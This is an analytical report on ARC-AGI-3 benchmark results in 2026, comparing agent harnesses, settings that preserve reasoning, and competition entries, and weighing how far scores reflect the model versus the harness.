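By July 2026, several teams had reported almost perfect scores on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema, a harness that makes the model identify the objects in a game, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema scored 98.98% with Anthropic's models and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the same games in the foundation's own test.

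Both Schema scores depend on a rule for replaying games with low scores. In the Anthropic runs, Claude Opus 4.8 played first. If it scored below 80 on a game, the stronger Claude Fable 5 also played that game, and Zeng and colleagues kept the higher of the two scores. The OpenAI runs used the same rule with two reasoning settings of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Keeping the better of two attempts introduces the same kind of selection bias that affects hyperparameter tuning. The rule also requires the score, which an agent does not see while playing and which nobody could calculate for a new game without human results for comparison. Each of the 25 games is worth 4 points of the average, so five games that went from 0 to 100 on the second attempt would add 20 points. Still, the rule cannot produce a solution that neither attempt found, so Schema must have solved nearly every public game efficiently at least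 once. Zeng and colleagues also disclosed the rule.

The larger uncertainty is whether Schema would do as well on hidden games. Its designers could study all 25 public games, and the models may have trained on material about them. Harness scores on these games vary widely on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where teams post their own results.

| Harness | Approach | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
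| Tycho | one long conversation per game, with a tested program of the rules | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | checks each proposed rule against the recorded history before acting | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | writes and verifies a Python model of the game | 99.0% | $400 |
| Read-Grep-Bash | searches the game log with code | 50.2% | not given |
| DreamTeam | six agent roles share files and a program of the rules | 38.1% | $18,000 |
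| Polyphony | builds a set of Python files for each game | 19.8% | $115 |
| OpenClaw | a general agent with memory and code tools | 5.2% | $2,912 |

These entries also used different language models at different times, so the gaps between their scores do not reflect the harnesses alone. Writing the rules as a program does not guarantee success, since DreamTeam did so and scored only 38.1% at 45 times the cost of baseline1.

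There is also evidence that results on public games predict results on hidden ones poorly. ARC Prize (2026), announcing the first of its mid-year competition prizes, described an entry whose best run had its extra machinery switched off. The entry's author had found that checks on the public games did not predict the leaderboard score well.

### When the harness forgets

Earlier in 2026, the foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It concluded that three recurring errors by the models explained why both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol played and found that much of its confusion came from the harness in the bare set-up.

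OpenAI's models reason in private before they reply. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost the record of its earliest moves as well as the reasoning behind them.

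OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and instead of deleting old messages, it used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

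The squared score may exaggerate the improvement in play. If both runs had finished the same levels, cutting the number of actions by a factor of about 1.7 would have tripled the score. In fact the model also finished more levels, so the improvement was real, but a tripled score does not mean the model learned the games three times as well.

These settings are hard to call environment-specific, because they contain no information about grids, keys or puzzles. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, and it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. Removing that reasoning is a little like giving DQN a single frame instead of a stack of four. On this view, the official 7.8% on the semi-private games understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

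Chollet largely accepted this argument. According to The Decoder, he said that general settings available to every customer were fair as long as testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. He also saw "a potential parity issue", since each company's models would be tested with settings that suit them. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and ran its test on the easier public games, so its 38.3% did not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

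OpenAI's result makes the earlier analysis of the models' errors harder to interpret. A model that repeats a failed idea may reason badly, or it may not have access to the reasoning that led it to reject the idea. The result does not refute the analysis, though, because OpenAI re-ran a newer model.

### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

By September 2026, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended.

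The difference was very large for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores and costs on the semi-private games at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how long it thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in $ thousand, Standard harness | Cost in $ thousand, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
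| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

More reasoning effort helped a lot with the Standard harness, and it cut the cost because the model solved games in fewer moves. The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the model still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. A plausible explanation is that the extra reasoning under the Standard harness went mostly into rebuilding what the model had already worked out.

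The Next Web's headline goes too far, though. The adapter supplies no knowledge of the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings on an easier set, so most of what GPT-6 Astra achieved must come from the model. Comparing its 99.9% with GPT-5.6's official 7.8% would exaggerate the model's progress, because the harness changed too. If the Standard harness stayed the same between July and September, the new model accounts for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the adapter for the rise from 62.7% to 99.9%. As with PPO's code details, this split would depend on the order of the changes. Checking that would require GPT-5.6's score with an adapter on the semi-private games, which is missing.

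The adapter's score is the right one for judging whether GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar puzzle game, because customers can use the model that way. By this measure it can, and ARC Prize reports that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, but those conditions can still favour some models. For example, a harness that keeps only written notes favours models that write good notes.

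Outsiders cannot inspect the reasoning the adapter preserves, so they cannot tell what information the model carries from one move to the next. Testing a commercial model with either the adapter or the Standard harness also means sending the semi-private games to the developer's servers, which the foundation acknowledges creates a small risk of leaks. Neither problem is evidence that GPT-6 Astra's score was inflated.

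### The results of December 2026

The foundation released its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, using a provider adapter, was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The table compares three models' scores with the Standard harness to their best scores. The best score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model. It is probably an adapter score, because the scores listed there for the other two models match their adapter scores.

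| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on best score. The best scores are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the models, while the Standard scores are more than 30 points apart. The foundation's list also shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, but both the model and the harness changed between those two scores.

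The foundation's annual competition tests the opposite approach, in which people engineer a system for the benchmark and then run it on games they have never seen. The programs have no internet access and limited computing power, so they cannot use the leading commercial models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. This is good evidence that engineering for the benchmark can carry over to new games within it. The foundation's early harness test had put that in doubt.

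*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Entrants can see that leaderboard while they are still submitting, so a team's highest score on it may be partly luck. The agent tests ideas about a game's rules with short batches of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. It runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics processor.

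Frieder did not train the model on the test games and credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 with the same model and agent software, but Frieder designed a separate procedure for each benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write candidate programs and another agent revises their answers. The exploration and rule files are part of the ARC-AGI-3 procedure.
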